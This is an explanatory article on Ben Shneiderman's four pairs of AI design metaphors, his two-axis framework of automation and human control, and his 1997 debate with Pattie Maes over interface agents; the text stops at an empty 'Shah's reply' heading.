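# Shneiderman's four pairs of design metaphors: autonomous agents and human-controlled tools

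## Where the four pairs come from

Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, sorts the ways of imagining a product built with artificial intelligence (AI) into four pairs. Each pair contrasts a machine modelled on a person or some other independent actor with one modelled on equipment that people operate. His 2020 paper *Design Lessons From AI's Two Grand Goals* includes the example of an assistant for travellers in an airport. One designer might imagine a mobile robot that talks with travellers, and another a touchscreen kiosk. Both devices could run on the same flight data and route-finding software, but the first designer started from the idea of a helpful member of staff and the second from a piece of airport equipment.

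A design metaphor, in this sense, is a familiar thing that a designer uses as the model for a new system, and it shapes the system's form, controls and wording. The choice affects the work from early on. The robot's builders need speech recognition that copes with a noisy hall, and they have to settle on a voice and on how the robot should approach strangers. The kiosk's builders need a readable map and a good place to put the kiosk, since travellers will have to walk to it. The advice is for designers more than for users. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI* published on the website Engadget, Shneiderman objects to designers taking the teammate as their model, but not to people calling their own computers teammates.

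### Direct manipulation and the three tests

Shneiderman's preference for human-controlled tools is decades older than the four pairs. He is an emeritus professor at the University of Maryland, where he was the founding director of the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory from 1983 to 2000. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. He was enthusiastic about AI at first. In *Human-Centered AI* (2021), an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls writing about its possibilities as a mathematics and physics student. His views shifted, he says, when he taught data processing at a community college and saw people struggle with things that seemed obvious to him. The psychologist Richard Mayer later trained him to run experiments on human subjects.

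Shneiderman's *Direct Manipulation* (1983) described an interface style he had noticed in programs that users were unusually fond of, including full-screen text editors, the spreadsheet VisiCalc and video games. In direct manipulation, the objects that matter stay visible on the screen. The user acts on them by pointing or pressing, without having to remember a command language. Each action is quick, small and reversible, and its effect shows immediately. Dragging a file into a trash can is a familiar example. Shneiderman's favourite example was driving, in which a driver turns the wheel to the left, watches the scene change and corrects the turn. He asked readers to imagine instead typing a command to turn left by thirty degrees, then another to find out where the car was.

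Some measurements supported Shneiderman, including a finding that people needed only half as long with full-screen editors as with editors that worked line by line. But neither kind of editor talked or took the initiative, so a result like that does not show whether the kiosk or the robot is the better design. Johnson and Roberts linked interface style to metaphor more plainly in *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer. They observed that direct-manipulation interfaces encourage users to think of a system as a tool, while interfaces that work through ordinary language encourage them to think of it as an assistant, an agent or a coworker. They did not say which of these users would come to prefer.

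By the mid-1990s Shneiderman had three tests for a user interface, which he named in the title of a 1995 article, *Comprehensible, Predictable, and Controllable User Interfaces*. A system is comprehensible if its users understand what it is doing, predictable if they can foresee what it will do, and controllable if they can change it. *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997) discusses a proposal for menus that adapt to the user. As someone picks items faster, the program infers growing skill and brings up advanced options. The change surprises the user, who has to stop and look. She may be unable to interpret what has happened, guess the next change or restore the old menu, so the design can fail all three tests.

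A system can be comprehensible to users who don't know how it works inside. A driver who switches on the ignition sets off complex algorithms in the engine's computer, but needs to understand only the action and its result. The tests apply to what the user encounters, so a designer can hide a great deal of machinery behind a simple control.

The 1997 paper already contains a rough version of one of the later contrasts, in which Shneiderman sets an "agent metaphor" against a "control-panel metaphor". He also debated this disagreement publicly that year with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. His evidence that users want control is uneven. He writes that he believes most of them do, and he points to pilots who disengage their autopilots and to owners of video recorders who doubt that they can program a recording. The second example is awkward for him because a video recorder has buttons and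 no agent, which suggests that a control panel can fail the three tests too.

Work from Shneiderman's own laboratory gives firmer support. HomeFinder and FilmFinder let people narrow down a collection of houses or films with sliders and buttons, and he reports that users found information faster this way than with natural-language queries. That work dates from the early 1990s, when language systems were weak, so the comparison would need to be repeated before the result could be applied to current language models.

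### Two goals for AI research

In February 2019 Shneiderman published an essay in The Conversation that compared AI researchers to alchemists and astrologers. He wrote that machines that look human and run largely on their own were "tempting dreams" that had distracted many researchers from systems that enhance what people can do. The 2020 paper is more conciliatory. In it, he reduces AI research to two goals and accepts both. The emulation goal is to build machines that match or exceed human abilities. The application goal is to use AI methods to build widely used products and services.

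Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his papers, says that designers "go astray" when they apply lessons from the emulation goal to the application goal. For example, a researcher who wants to understand walking has a good reason to build a robot with two legs, but a company that inspects pipes does not. Shneiderman says that devices for pipe inspection, bomb disposal and rescue typically run on wheels or treads, with a human at the controls. If the company asks for legs anyway, it is treating a research question as a product requirement. He borrows a phrase from Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, for the habit behind such choices, the "obstacle of animism", which is the tendency to model machines on living things.

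The emulation goal does not itself require a human-like product, though. A chess program that beats every grandmaster meets the goal in its domain without a face, a voice or a name. The rule therefore concerns an inference that designers need not make, from "this machine should perform as well as a person" to "this machine should resemble a person". Shneiderman claims only that the emulation goal "often" encouraged this inference. That is a historical claim, and a reader can find the four pairs useful for comparing designs without accepting that the mistaken designs began in the research laboratory.

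The book renames emulation the science goal and application the innovation goal, and changes their wording slightly. According to the abstract of the book's chapter *Science and Innovation Goals* (2022), researchers who pursue the science goal study how people perceive, think and move, and how computational agents work, then use that knowledge to build machines that equal or outdo people at their tasks. The wording now puts understanding first. The innovation goal is to develop widely used products and services by applying the methods of human-centered AI, Shneiderman's name for his own approach, whereas the 2020 version referred simply to AI methods. This small change builds part of his conclusion into the definition, because a popular product that departs from his methods no longer clearly counts as a success for the innovation goal.

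Shneiderman cautioned in 2020 that the two goals are extremes and that most people's views lie somewhere between them. He kept to this position in his 2022 Scientific American essay, *Artificial Intelligence Needs Both Pragmatists and Blue-Sky Visionaries*.

### The pairs and their names

Each of the four pairs describes a point where Shneiderman thinks the two goals lead to different designs. Each pair takes up two rows in the table, with the side closer to the emulation goal first.

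| Pair | Name in 2020 | Name in 2022 | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intelligent agent | Intelligent agent | Software presented as knowing, deciding and acting on a user's behalf | The bow-tied helper in Apple's 1987 Knowledge Navigator video |
| 1 | Powerful tool | Supertool | A highly automated tool that extends a person's abilities and stays under that person's control | The Bloomberg Terminal, a workstation for financial data |
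| 2 | Simulated teammate | Teammate | A machine designed to act as a partner or collaborator in a shared task | A rescue robot that describes its camera images to the operators in text messages |
| 2 | Teleoperated device | Tele-bot | A device, often remote and partly automatic, that a human operator directs and answers for | The da Vinci system, whose instruments a surgeon guides from a console |
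| 3 | Autonomous system | Assured autonomy | Independent operation made trustworthy by proof, testing and built-in limits | A driverless car that its makers have tested to run without human oversight |
| 3 | Supervisory control | Control center | A staffed place or screen from which people watch, direct and correct automated systems | A hospital room with displays for monitoring patients |
| 4 | Humanoid robot | Social robot | A robot designed to engage people through human-like or animal-like looks, speech or emotion | The talking airport robot |
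| 4 | Mechanoid appliance | Active appliance | A device that senses and acts by itself within a narrow task that its user sets | A dishwasher |

The first pair is about who decides, the second about how a person and a machine divide a task, the third about what makes it safe to let a system run, and the fourth largely about looks and manner. One product can therefore fit more than one pair. NASA's Mars rovers, for example, are tele-bots in Shneiderman's terms, and dozens of operators run them from a control center. Human-controlled tools are not necessarily less automated, because he treats automation and human control as separate scales. A drone that hovers by itself, returns to its take-off point and follows a chosen route is still a tele-bot for him, because an operator directs the flight.

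The names took time to settle. In 2021 Shneiderman was still pairing teammates with "tele-operated devices", and assured autonomy with "supervised autonomy". On the equipment side, the final names are mostly livelier versions of the old ones, and "supertool" is easier to sell than "powerful tool". The changes on the other side, which he likes less, are more substantial and make it a more serious opponent. "Simulated teammate" lost its first word, which implied that the partnership was a pretence. "Autonomous system" became "assured autonomy", which implies that the engineers on that side have a method for earning trust. "Humanoid robot" became "social robot", which shifts attention from the robot's shape to how it deals with people, and makes room for robots that look like animals.

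He also changed the conjunction from "or" to "and". The 2020 headings present each pair as a choice, as in "intelligent agent or powerful tool". In the book's contents list, which Shneiderman (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, put online before publication, the chapters are "Intelligent agents and supertools", "Teammates and tele-bots", "Assured autonomy and control centers" and "Social robots and active appliances". The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) is a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines. Its *Book Review* (2022) still writes each pair with "vs", calls the pairs dichotomies and remarks that Shneiderman prefers one side.

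The middle course predates the new conjunction, since one stated purpose of the 2020 paper was to help designers find workable "compromise" designs. The book calls them "combined" designs, which is friendlier because in a compromise both sides give something up. For the airport, a combined design might be a kiosk that also takes spoken questions, which would help a traveller who cannot read the screen.

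Shneiderman's description of a combined design favours the tool side more than the word "combined" suggests. The design adds a limited set of mature, proven features from teammate models to a device that a person controls, directly or from a distance. A kiosk with speech recognition easily fits this description, but a talking robot with a touchscreen on its chest fits only if the traveller or someone else is actually directing it.

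Shneiderman's other work from these years also favors the second term in each pair. Months after the 2020 paper, he made a "plea" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) to move language and imagery away from intelligent autonomous teammates and towards tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices. According to the chapter abstract for *Science and Innovation Goals*, the designers who succeed don't copy people. They build the four kinds of product that come second in the pairs, from the supertool to the active appliance. In an October 2021 lecture, *Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), he labelled examples of those four, from spelling correction to implanted pacemakers, but no examples of their opposites.

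Shneiderman's position has not changed since. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shneiderman (2026) writes that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)" and blames the word "agent" for many misconceptions about AI. He proposes an interface for ChatGPT that keeps a box where the user types a request in ordinary language and adds check boxes for goal, style, tone and format. This is a combined design by the book's definition, with the conversational part inside a control panel.

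## Why Shneiderman thinks high automation and high human control can go together

The four kinds of design that Shneiderman prefers, from the supertool to the active appliance, all combine a lot of automation with a person in charge. Many designers would have seen this as a contradiction, because they thought of automation as a single scale on which more automation meant less human control.

### Levels of automation

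The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Other researchers widely adopted their ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. It always reports what it did at level 7, only on request at level 8, and at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

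The list works well for a single decision, such as whether a robot arm should close its grip. Someone who has to approve the action has more control than someone who has ten seconds to veto it, and both have more control than someone who learns of it afterwards. The list is harder to apply when a single level has to describe a whole machine.

In a February 2020 paper subtitled *Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy*, Shneiderman calls the list "mind-limiting". He objects that it leads designers to think they can add automation only by taking control away from people. He finds the same assumption in the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) six levels of car automation, which run from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car matches a human driver in every situation.

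Other researchers had already found the list too simple. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine could then have high automation at one stage and low automation at another. Shneiderman thinks even this version makes full automation look like the goal. Sheridan said that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

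Sheridan's work also included supervisory control, which does not fit a simple trade-off between automation and human control. *Humanwashing* (2026) recounts that he and his colleagues distinguished it from direct remote operation. Under supervisory control, it explains, a machine makes some decisions by itself while a person monitors it and can step in to operate or reprogram it. The person gives up the moment-to-moment decisions but still directs the machine. Shneiderman used the same term for his control centers in 2020, so his argument draws partly on Sheridan's work, although he criticises Sheridan's list.

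### Two axes and four regions

Shneiderman's 2020 framework is a chart with one axis for how much the computer does automatically and another for how much control people have, so a design can be high on both. He compares the chart's four regions by imagining four versions of a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients.

| Automation | Human control | Shneiderman's examples | The pain-relief device |
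|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals |
| Low | High | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose; a lock blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours |
| High | Low | Automatic transmissions, anti-lock brakes, airbags | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors |
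| High | High | Phone cameras, elevators, thermostats | The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a suitable dose, and staff in a hospital control center monitor hundreds of devices |

Shneiderman says that designers should "often, but not always" aim for high automation with high human control. Piano playing is one exception, because people do it partly for the satisfaction of mastering the instrument, and automation would defeat that purpose. Airbags are another, because they have to inflate before anyone could make a decision. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) takes a stricter view than Shneiderman. It describes high automation with low human control as a problem region, and gives the example of trading algorithms that could upset a market before any trader can react. Shneiderman accepts that region for predictable tasks such as changing gear, and warns only about the outer edges of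 the chart.

One extreme is excessive automation. Shneiderman's examples include the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the pilots' manual did not mention. He also cites the US investigators of a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, who warned against introducing automation "because we can". The other extreme is excessive human control, which lets people make deadly mistakes. He recommends safeguards such as ignition locks that test a driver's breath for alcohol, train controls that limit speed on curves, and self-cleaning ovens whose doors stay locked above 600°F.

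These safeguards are hard to reconcile with the view that the two axes are fully independent. The oven lock is automatic, and it works by taking a decision away from the cook. Shneiderman approves of it, so he accepts the old trade-off between automation and human control in at least some cases. He denies only that it must hold for the machine as a whole.

The pain-relief devices raise another difficulty: whose control counts. With the simpler trigger device, the patient controls the size and frequency of the doses within fixed limits. In the more automated version, the software chooses the dose, though the patient still decides when to ask for one and gets an explanation of why limits matter. Control has grown mainly for the hospital staff, who can now watch every device and review its records. A patient who wants a larger dose might not agree that human control is high.

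Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work. Without them, where a design belongs on the chart is a matter of judgment, and even people who like the chart can disagree. For example, Tong (2026) calls the two axes independent in the review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* and places a word processor with a spell-checker low on both, but Shneiderman gives spell-checking as an example of automation that carefully preserves the user's control.

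### Four types of control

The chart shows that a design can combine high automation with high control, but not how. Shneiderman (2022) comes closer to explaining this in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, an essay for the US National Academy of Engineering, where he distinguishes four types of control.

Degree of control refers to how much automated help a person chooses to take. A driver whose car can park itself may still prefer to park by hand. In shared control, the person and the computer handle different parts of a task. In satellite navigation, for example, the user enters the destination and departure time, the software proposes routes based on traffic, and the user picks the shortest or the most scenic. With a phone camera, the user frames the picture and chooses the moment, while the camera sets the aperture and focus and corrects for shaky hands.

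Time frames of control separate decisions by how often they are made. On an airliner, automatic systems control the engines every millisecond, and pilots control the plane from minute to minute. Ground controllers and airline managers make hourly decisions about speed, altitude and changes to the flight plan, and managers make weekly decisions about maintenance. The pilots lose no useful control when software makes the millisecond adjustments, because no human could make them.

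In evolution of control, people hand over more control to a device as it improves. Early automatic transmissions performed poorly, and engineers needed decades to make them generally better than people at changing gear. This type supports Shneiderman's argument less than the others do, because drivers of automatic cars have given up most of their control over the gears. They can still take over on steep hills and icy roads. Drivers accepted this trade-off because few of them wanted to choose the gear themselves.

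Shneiderman applies this thinking to driving. He picks out five tasks, while noting that there are dozens:

- **Choosing a route:** mostly the driver's job, though software can show the options.
- **Responding to emergency vehicles:** fully under human control, because a driver may have to follow a police officer's hand signals or spoken orders.
- **Parking:** open to a high degree of automation.
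- **Controlling speed:** the driver picks the speed and can leave cruise control to hold it.
- **Following a lane:** open to full automation in some circumstances.

A single level for the whole car would hide these differences. But the SAE standard is closer to Shneiderman's approach than his criticism suggests. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the levels, quotes a provision that each level reflects the manufacturer's intentions for a particular feature. The standard also allows one system to have features at different levels in different conditions. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023) reads Shneiderman's own chart in a similar way, pointing out that one system can offer several features, each with its own mix of automation and control.

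Driving can be divided into tasks, but the tasks are not independent, because one driver has to attend to all of them. If the car has handled the speed and the lane for an hour, the driver may not be watching the road when they suddenly have to obey a police officer.

### A thermostat as a test case

Shneiderman often uses the thermostat as an example of high automation combined with high human control. He says homeowners are happy to let it run the heating from minute to minute, but want to control the temperature over hours and days.

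Suppose a thermostat checks the temperature once a minute and each time either runs the boiler or leaves it off. That makes 60 × 24 = 1,440 automatic decisions a day. The owner has chosen four settings: 20°C from 6 a.m. to 9 a.m., 16°C until 5 p.m., 20°C until 10 p.m. and 15°C overnight. The thermostat follows the owner's settings in all 1,440 decisions, 480 of them under the overnight setting.

The owner of a heater with only an on/off switch makes every decision herself. She cannot make any while she is asleep or at work, so the room is often too hot or too cold. If control means getting the temperature she wants, the thermostat gives her more of it, even though it automates 1,440 decisions a day and the switch automates none. Automation and control can rise together because she chooses the target temperature and the thermostat turns the boiler on and off to reach it.

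Suppose next that the owner comes home ill at 2 p.m., when the setting is 16°C and the room is at 17°C. The device keeps the boiler off, but she wants it on. If she can override the setting, she can turn the boiler on, but if a landlord has locked the controls, it stays off. No design can give both her and the device control over whether the boiler runs during that minute.

A thermostat that learns is a harder case. Suppose a newer model works out the four temperatures from the owner's habits. It still makes 1,440 decisions about the boiler, but it now also makes the four choices that gave her control. She can take those choices back if the display shows what the device has inferred and lets her change it, as Shneiderman's three tests would require. She still gives up control over any setting she leaves to the device.

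Automation and human control can therefore increase together when they apply to different decisions or time scales, but they can still conflict over a single decision at a single moment. Shneiderman asks, for example, whether cars should prevent people from driving more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. This would save many lives but could delay a parent rushing an injured child to hospital. He presents this as a difficult trade-off and does not settle it.

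### The dispute over the two axes

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, doubt that Shneiderman's framework can combine high automation with high human control. They see an "inherent conflict" between giving people control and using automation that largely controls itself. They say human-centered models deal with this conflict simply by requiring limits on what the automation may do. They also object that the framework relies on supervision, in which people mostly monitor a system and occasionally step in. They argue that people are bad at this because they get bored, tired and distracted.

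Their paper describes an imaginary typewriter that writes by itself. An author could edit its output, but "editing is not writing", and she might not feel responsible for the result. This example challenges Shneiderman better than the general claim that automation and control conflict. The thermostat's owner cares about the temperature, not when the boiler runs, so four settings give her all the control she wants. An author usually cares about the individual sentences. Control over the large decisions is enough only if the person is happy to let the machine make the small ones.

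Pacailler, Yahoodik, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Beyond a Two-Dimensional Framework*, want to add to the chart, not replace it, because they think it leaves out the user and the situation. Someone busy with several tasks may have little attention left for a complex automated system, and ordinary users may lack the knowledge or interest to control one. Pacailler and colleagues cite a survey in which 83% of drivers could not predict how adaptive cruise control would behave in a given situation. More control can even do harm. Older antivirus programs asked users what to do about every virus, and people who knew little about security could easily choose wrongly. Newer programs can quarantine infected files automatically.

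Shneiderman had already responded to objections like these, as The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) reports. Some designers want to leave out controls because people make mistakes and few will bother to learn the controls. He argues that a well-designed interface can deal with both problems. He also calls it "misguided" to treat automation and control as a zero-sum game, since designers can combine high automation for some tasks with high human control for creative tasks and matters of personal preference. This reply is sensible, but it gives some tasks to the machine and others to the person, which is more modest than claiming that the axes are independent.

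He is less confident about supervision. The National Academy essay suggests that AI could help people stay vigilant by alerting them and giving them immediate feedback on their performance. The February 2020 paper lists vigilance and the loss of human skills among the difficult questions that remain.

Sympathetic readers also tend to state the idea cautiously. In its review of the book, HFES interprets the goal as maximizing automation while still allowing the highest level of human supervisory control. On this reading, the need for control limits automation, so the two are compatible but not independent. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also accepts that they are compatible, but calls the framework "programmatic" and tries to explain the processes that would make the combination work.

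The problem becomes harder when software works alone for longer. Near the end of his 2026 paper on control panels, Shneiderman quotes Ryen White, a search researcher, who finds questions of control especially interesting now that AI can tackle long, complex tasks. The owner's four settings determine what the thermostat should do at any temperature. A request in ordinary language leaves far more open, and software that works on it for hours may make many choices that the user never considered. Shneiderman's check boxes would let the user settle some of these choices in advance and revise others later, but only if the designer thought to put them on the panel.

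## Intelligent agents and supertools

In 1997, Shneiderman and Pattie Maes disagreed about who or what should make the choices that a user's request leaves open. Maes, whose group at the MIT Media Lab built "software agents", wanted to leave many of them to programs that had learned the user's interests. Shneiderman wanted users to make the choices, with the help of better displays. They debated the question at two conferences that year, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

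### The 1997 debate

Maes named four ways an agent differs from ordinary software. It is personalised, so it holds a record of one user's habits and interests. It is proactive, so it can act on that record without waiting for a command. It keeps running while the user does something else, and it adapts as the user's interests change. Maes borrowed the word "agent" from travel agents, who buy tickets for customers whose preferences they know. She avoided the phrase "intelligent agent", which Shneiderman later used to name her side of the pair.

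Her group built Letizia, which collected keywords from the web pages a person visited, then searched ahead through the links on the current page for matching pages. It might point a scuba diver reading an entertainment site to diving pages a few links away. The group also built Kasbah, which bought and sold second-hand goods by bargaining with other people's agents. A student could offer a U2 album for $12, set a lowest price of $9 and a deadline two months away, and tell the program to wait until near the deadline before lowering the price.

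Maes thought that computing had outgrown direct manipulation. Twenty years earlier, a computer held only what its owner had put there. The web changed constantly and nobody had organised it, its users had little training, and they had more and more to keep track of. Her best argument didn't depend on any of this. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want someone else to repair it. Shneiderman usually proposes a better interface instead of an agent, but that doesn't help people who don't want to do the task themselves.

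Shneiderman's strongest example was a chart of about 4,700 young offenders, showing each one's age and the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. Many cases had run past the official limit of 25 days. His team took some odd lines on the chart for a bug, but clicking on them revealed young people from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same drug charge after police raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display. Software can now find many patterns that nobody told it to look for, so this argument has weakened. He also argued that people who can see what a command will do, and can reverse it, can take responsibility for the result.

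Shneiderman and Maes both made concessions. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to bypass them. She accepted that people who delegate a task give up control over its details and learn less about it. She had also chosen problems where mistakes did little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right.

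Shneiderman conceded "half a point", saying that software could adapt below the surface as long as its visible behaviour stayed predictable. A computer constantly rearranges the space on its disk, for example, but users still find their files where they saved them. He also praised Firefly, a recommendation service that Maes had helped to found, but pointed out that its website never mentioned agents. Maes replied that Firefly still used an agent, and that the agent didn't need a cartoon face. By this point they agreed about a great deal, and their main remaining dispute was how far software should take the initiative.

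Maes had a good explanation for their remaining disagreement. She said Shneiderman mostly studied professionals working with well-organised data, while she was thinking of untrained people on a chaotic web. She suggested keeping the sliders in his FilmFinder and adding an agent to highlight films a user might like. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, similarly proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation, using a meeting-scheduling program as his example.

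Neither speaker reported an experiment that compared an agent with a direct-manipulation interface on the same task. Shneiderman closed by pleading for studies of real users.

Shneiderman described the disagreement more starkly in his 2021 essay. He allows that both views have value but calls it dangerous to start from machine autonomy, which he links to stock-market flash crashes and the Boeing 737 MAX disasters. This is a little unfair to Maes, who had limited her case to errors that would do little harm. The two met again on a conference panel in May 2021. For that panel, Wang, Maes and colleagues (2021) asked in *Designing AI to Work WITH or FOR People?* whether the supertool or the collaborator was the better metaphor.

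### What each term asks of a designer

Suppose a company wants software that helps travellers when an airline cancels their flight. Its designers would soon have to answer the same five questions whichever metaphor they started from.

| Question | Intelligent agent | Supertool |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts an action? | The software may book a new flight as soon as it detects the cancellation | The traveller books, though the software may alert her and suggest flights |
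| What does she see beforehand? | Possibly nothing, since the aim is to save her attention | The available flights, with the price and arrival time of each |
| How does she undo it? | She asks the agent to change the booking, or vetoes it within a set time | She presses a cancel button that stays on the screen |
| How does the software refer to itself? | Often as "I", sometimes with a name | It doesn't; the screen reads "Flight booked" |
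| Who gets the credit or blame? | The wording points to the agent | The wording points to the traveller for her choice and to the company for faults |

A designer can answer each of these questions separately. Maes's agents mostly had no face and did not converse, so a designer can build a highly proactive program that never uses the word "I". Supertools can take some initiative too. Slides from a keynote by Shneiderman list autocompletion among the supertools, and autocompletion suggests words without being asked. The user stays in charge because her text doesn't change until she accepts a suggestion.

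Some actions are hard to undo under either metaphor. Once Kasbah has sold the album, the student can't simply undo the sale, and a traveller who picks a non-refundable ticket can't get a refund, however clear the list of options was. The information users see beforehand matters most in these cases, and a supertool's designer has promised to show it.

Shneiderman objected that talk of autonomous agents makes the computer seem responsible. Brookings, a US research institute, makes the same point about company statements: responsibility looks vaguer when a company says its system "decided" something than when it says it configured, tested and released a model with known limitations. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, but did not see why this problem was specific to agents. She had a point, since an official using an ordinary database can also say "the computer won't let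 me." The agent metaphor makes this excuse easier, and the wording of a screen can make it harder, but neither determines who is responsible.

### The camera and the Bloomberg Terminal

At one of the debates, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's own autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and most of his pictures came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, but Wexelblat didn't know this. He pointed it at the stage in general and got sharp pictures of the poster in the background. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving no instructions, Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer for designing a camera that gave too little feedback.

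Shneiderman used the story to argue against agents, but it is equally an argument against poorly designed tools. The camera failed his test of comprehensibility because the photographer could not tell where it was focusing. Many digital cameras now mark the focus area on a screen and show the picture immediately, so the photographer would have noticed the mistake after one shot. Cameras have become much more automatic since 1997, and in this respect they have also become easier to control.

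In his 2021 essay, Shneiderman says that digital cameras contain a lot of AI but still let users take the picture they want, and that more advanced models give them more control. The newsletter Humane Ingenuity gives the example of apps that use machine learning to improve photographs taken at night. Such an app may not let users decide how bright the night looks, though, and a photographer who wanted a dark street would need a control for that.

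Shneiderman's other favourite supertool is the Bloomberg Terminal, which he expects to become a prototype for more advanced applications. It fits a goal he described in 1997, when he complained that screens showed only about 40 icons and said he wanted 4,000 items or more, arranged so that people could see all the possibilities. A trader who can compare many prices and charts at once has less need for software that predicts which one she wants.

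The Terminal also illustrates Maes's explanation for their disagreement well. Its users are professionals, and its data is well organised. They have to learn short codes to call up many of its functions. People will make that effort for a tool they use all day at work, but a traveller with one cancelled flight won't. The camera is better evidence that a supertool can serve people with no training.

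### Heer's shared representations

A camera's user chooses the subject and the camera handles the focus, so the two rarely conflict. In many kinds of office work, though, either the person or the program could plausibly take the next step. In *Agency plus Automation* (2019), Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, describes systems for three such tasks: cleaning up data, exploring it and translating text. All of them build proactive suggestions into an interface that the user operates.

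His solution, which he calls a shared representation, is a way of describing steps in a task that both the person and the software can use. In the data-cleaning system, the steps are transformations of a table. Suppose an analyst has a column with entries like "Lyon, France" and wants the city and the country in separate columns. She selects a comma, and the program proposes splitting the column there. If she accepts, the program adds the split to a script, a list of steps it can run again on next month's data. She can also write or change a step herself. Her steps take the same form as the program's, so the program can use them to predict what she will want next.

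This is a clear example of the combined design. Predictive models run inside the program, and the analyst sees explicit choices. The program makes suggestions without being asked, which partly meets Maes's demand for initiative. The design also suits Shneiderman, because the analyst gets a record that she or a colleague can inspect and edit. Maes and Shneiderman don't have to settle who is in charge, because the analyst can accept a suggestion at one step and ignore one at the next.

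In the slides for a talk, *Agency + Automation*, Heer (2018) lists problems with both automation and user control. The dangers of automation include inaccurate methods and the loss of expertise. But people also make mistakes, cannot cope with very large jobs and give too much weight to whatever is in front of them. Their intentions can also be ambiguous, which makes it hard for a program to infer what they want from a click.

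People can now give the same work to a chatbot. In *How Wranglers Shape Wrangling*, He, Rezig and colleagues (2026) watched 40 people clean data, each with one of four tools: a programming notebook, Excel, ChatGPT or the visual data-cleaning tool OpenRefine. No tool had a consistent advantage, and results varied among people using the same tool. Interfaces that kept the data in view encouraged people to fix problems as they noticed them. More abstract interfaces encouraged planned, systematic changes but took more mental effort. With roughly ten people per tool, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, it does not support a general claim that visible controls are better than conversation, or the reverse.

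### A control panel for a chatbot

In 1997 Shneiderman told his audience that natural-language interaction had not been a success and that direct manipulation was "the surviving technology". In his April 2026 proposal, the user starts with a request in ordinary language, which is a considerable concession. He now objects that chatbot screens give users little help in writing such requests.

ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude show the user a nearly blank box. Shneiderman would add two sample requests, one for a coming-of-age story set in Seattle in 1960 and one for a job application. He would also put four columns of check boxes below the box. Users could choose goals such as fiction, journalism or a résumé; styles such as academic, concise or humorous; tones such as sarcastic or empathetic; and formats such as a bullet list or a sonnet. Each column would have a link to more options.

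The panel relies on recognition rather than recall. Recalling something means producing it from memory, as in a fill-in-the-blank exam question. Recognising something means picking it out when it is in front of you, as in a multiple-choice question, which is usually easier. Shneiderman says that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles and that most users are unaware of them. Users are unlikely to ask for an option they have never seen.

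The panel in his illustration has boxes for 7 goals, 6 styles, 7 tones and 6 formats. Even if the user picks only one from each column, there are 1,764 combinations. Some are silly, such as a résumé in the form of a limerick. For the Seattle story, a user might tick fiction, conversational, empathetic and paragraphs, read the result, and then swap empathetic for sarcastic to see what changes. It is easy to experiment because each change is small and reversible.

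The check boxes can set how the story sounds, but none of the 1,764 combinations determines what happens to the boy in Seattle. The user has to type that herself or leave it to the model. Shneiderman's examples of successful panels come from restaurant reservations, airlines, hotels and Amazon, where the important choices are things like the date and the number of guests. A story has far fewer choices of that kind.

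Shneiderman plans for the panel to change. AI could set the defaults, adjust them to the context and make recommendations, and more panels could appear as the user refines her request. He expects that more people would then take on ambitious tasks and that experts would become "SuperExperts". The paper reports no user tests of these ideas.

The nearest available evidence comes from *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), which compared three versions of a website for finding live events: one with filters and keyword search, one with a chatbot, and a hybrid with both. Adding the chatbot to the filters did no detectable harm. Conversational AI alone did little harm when users had a specific target in mind, such as a hotel in a certain place. The result suggests that a panel and a prompt can share a screen without interfering with each other. The experiment did not test Shneiderman's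 claim that adding a panel to a chatbot helps people write better requests.

### Shah's reply

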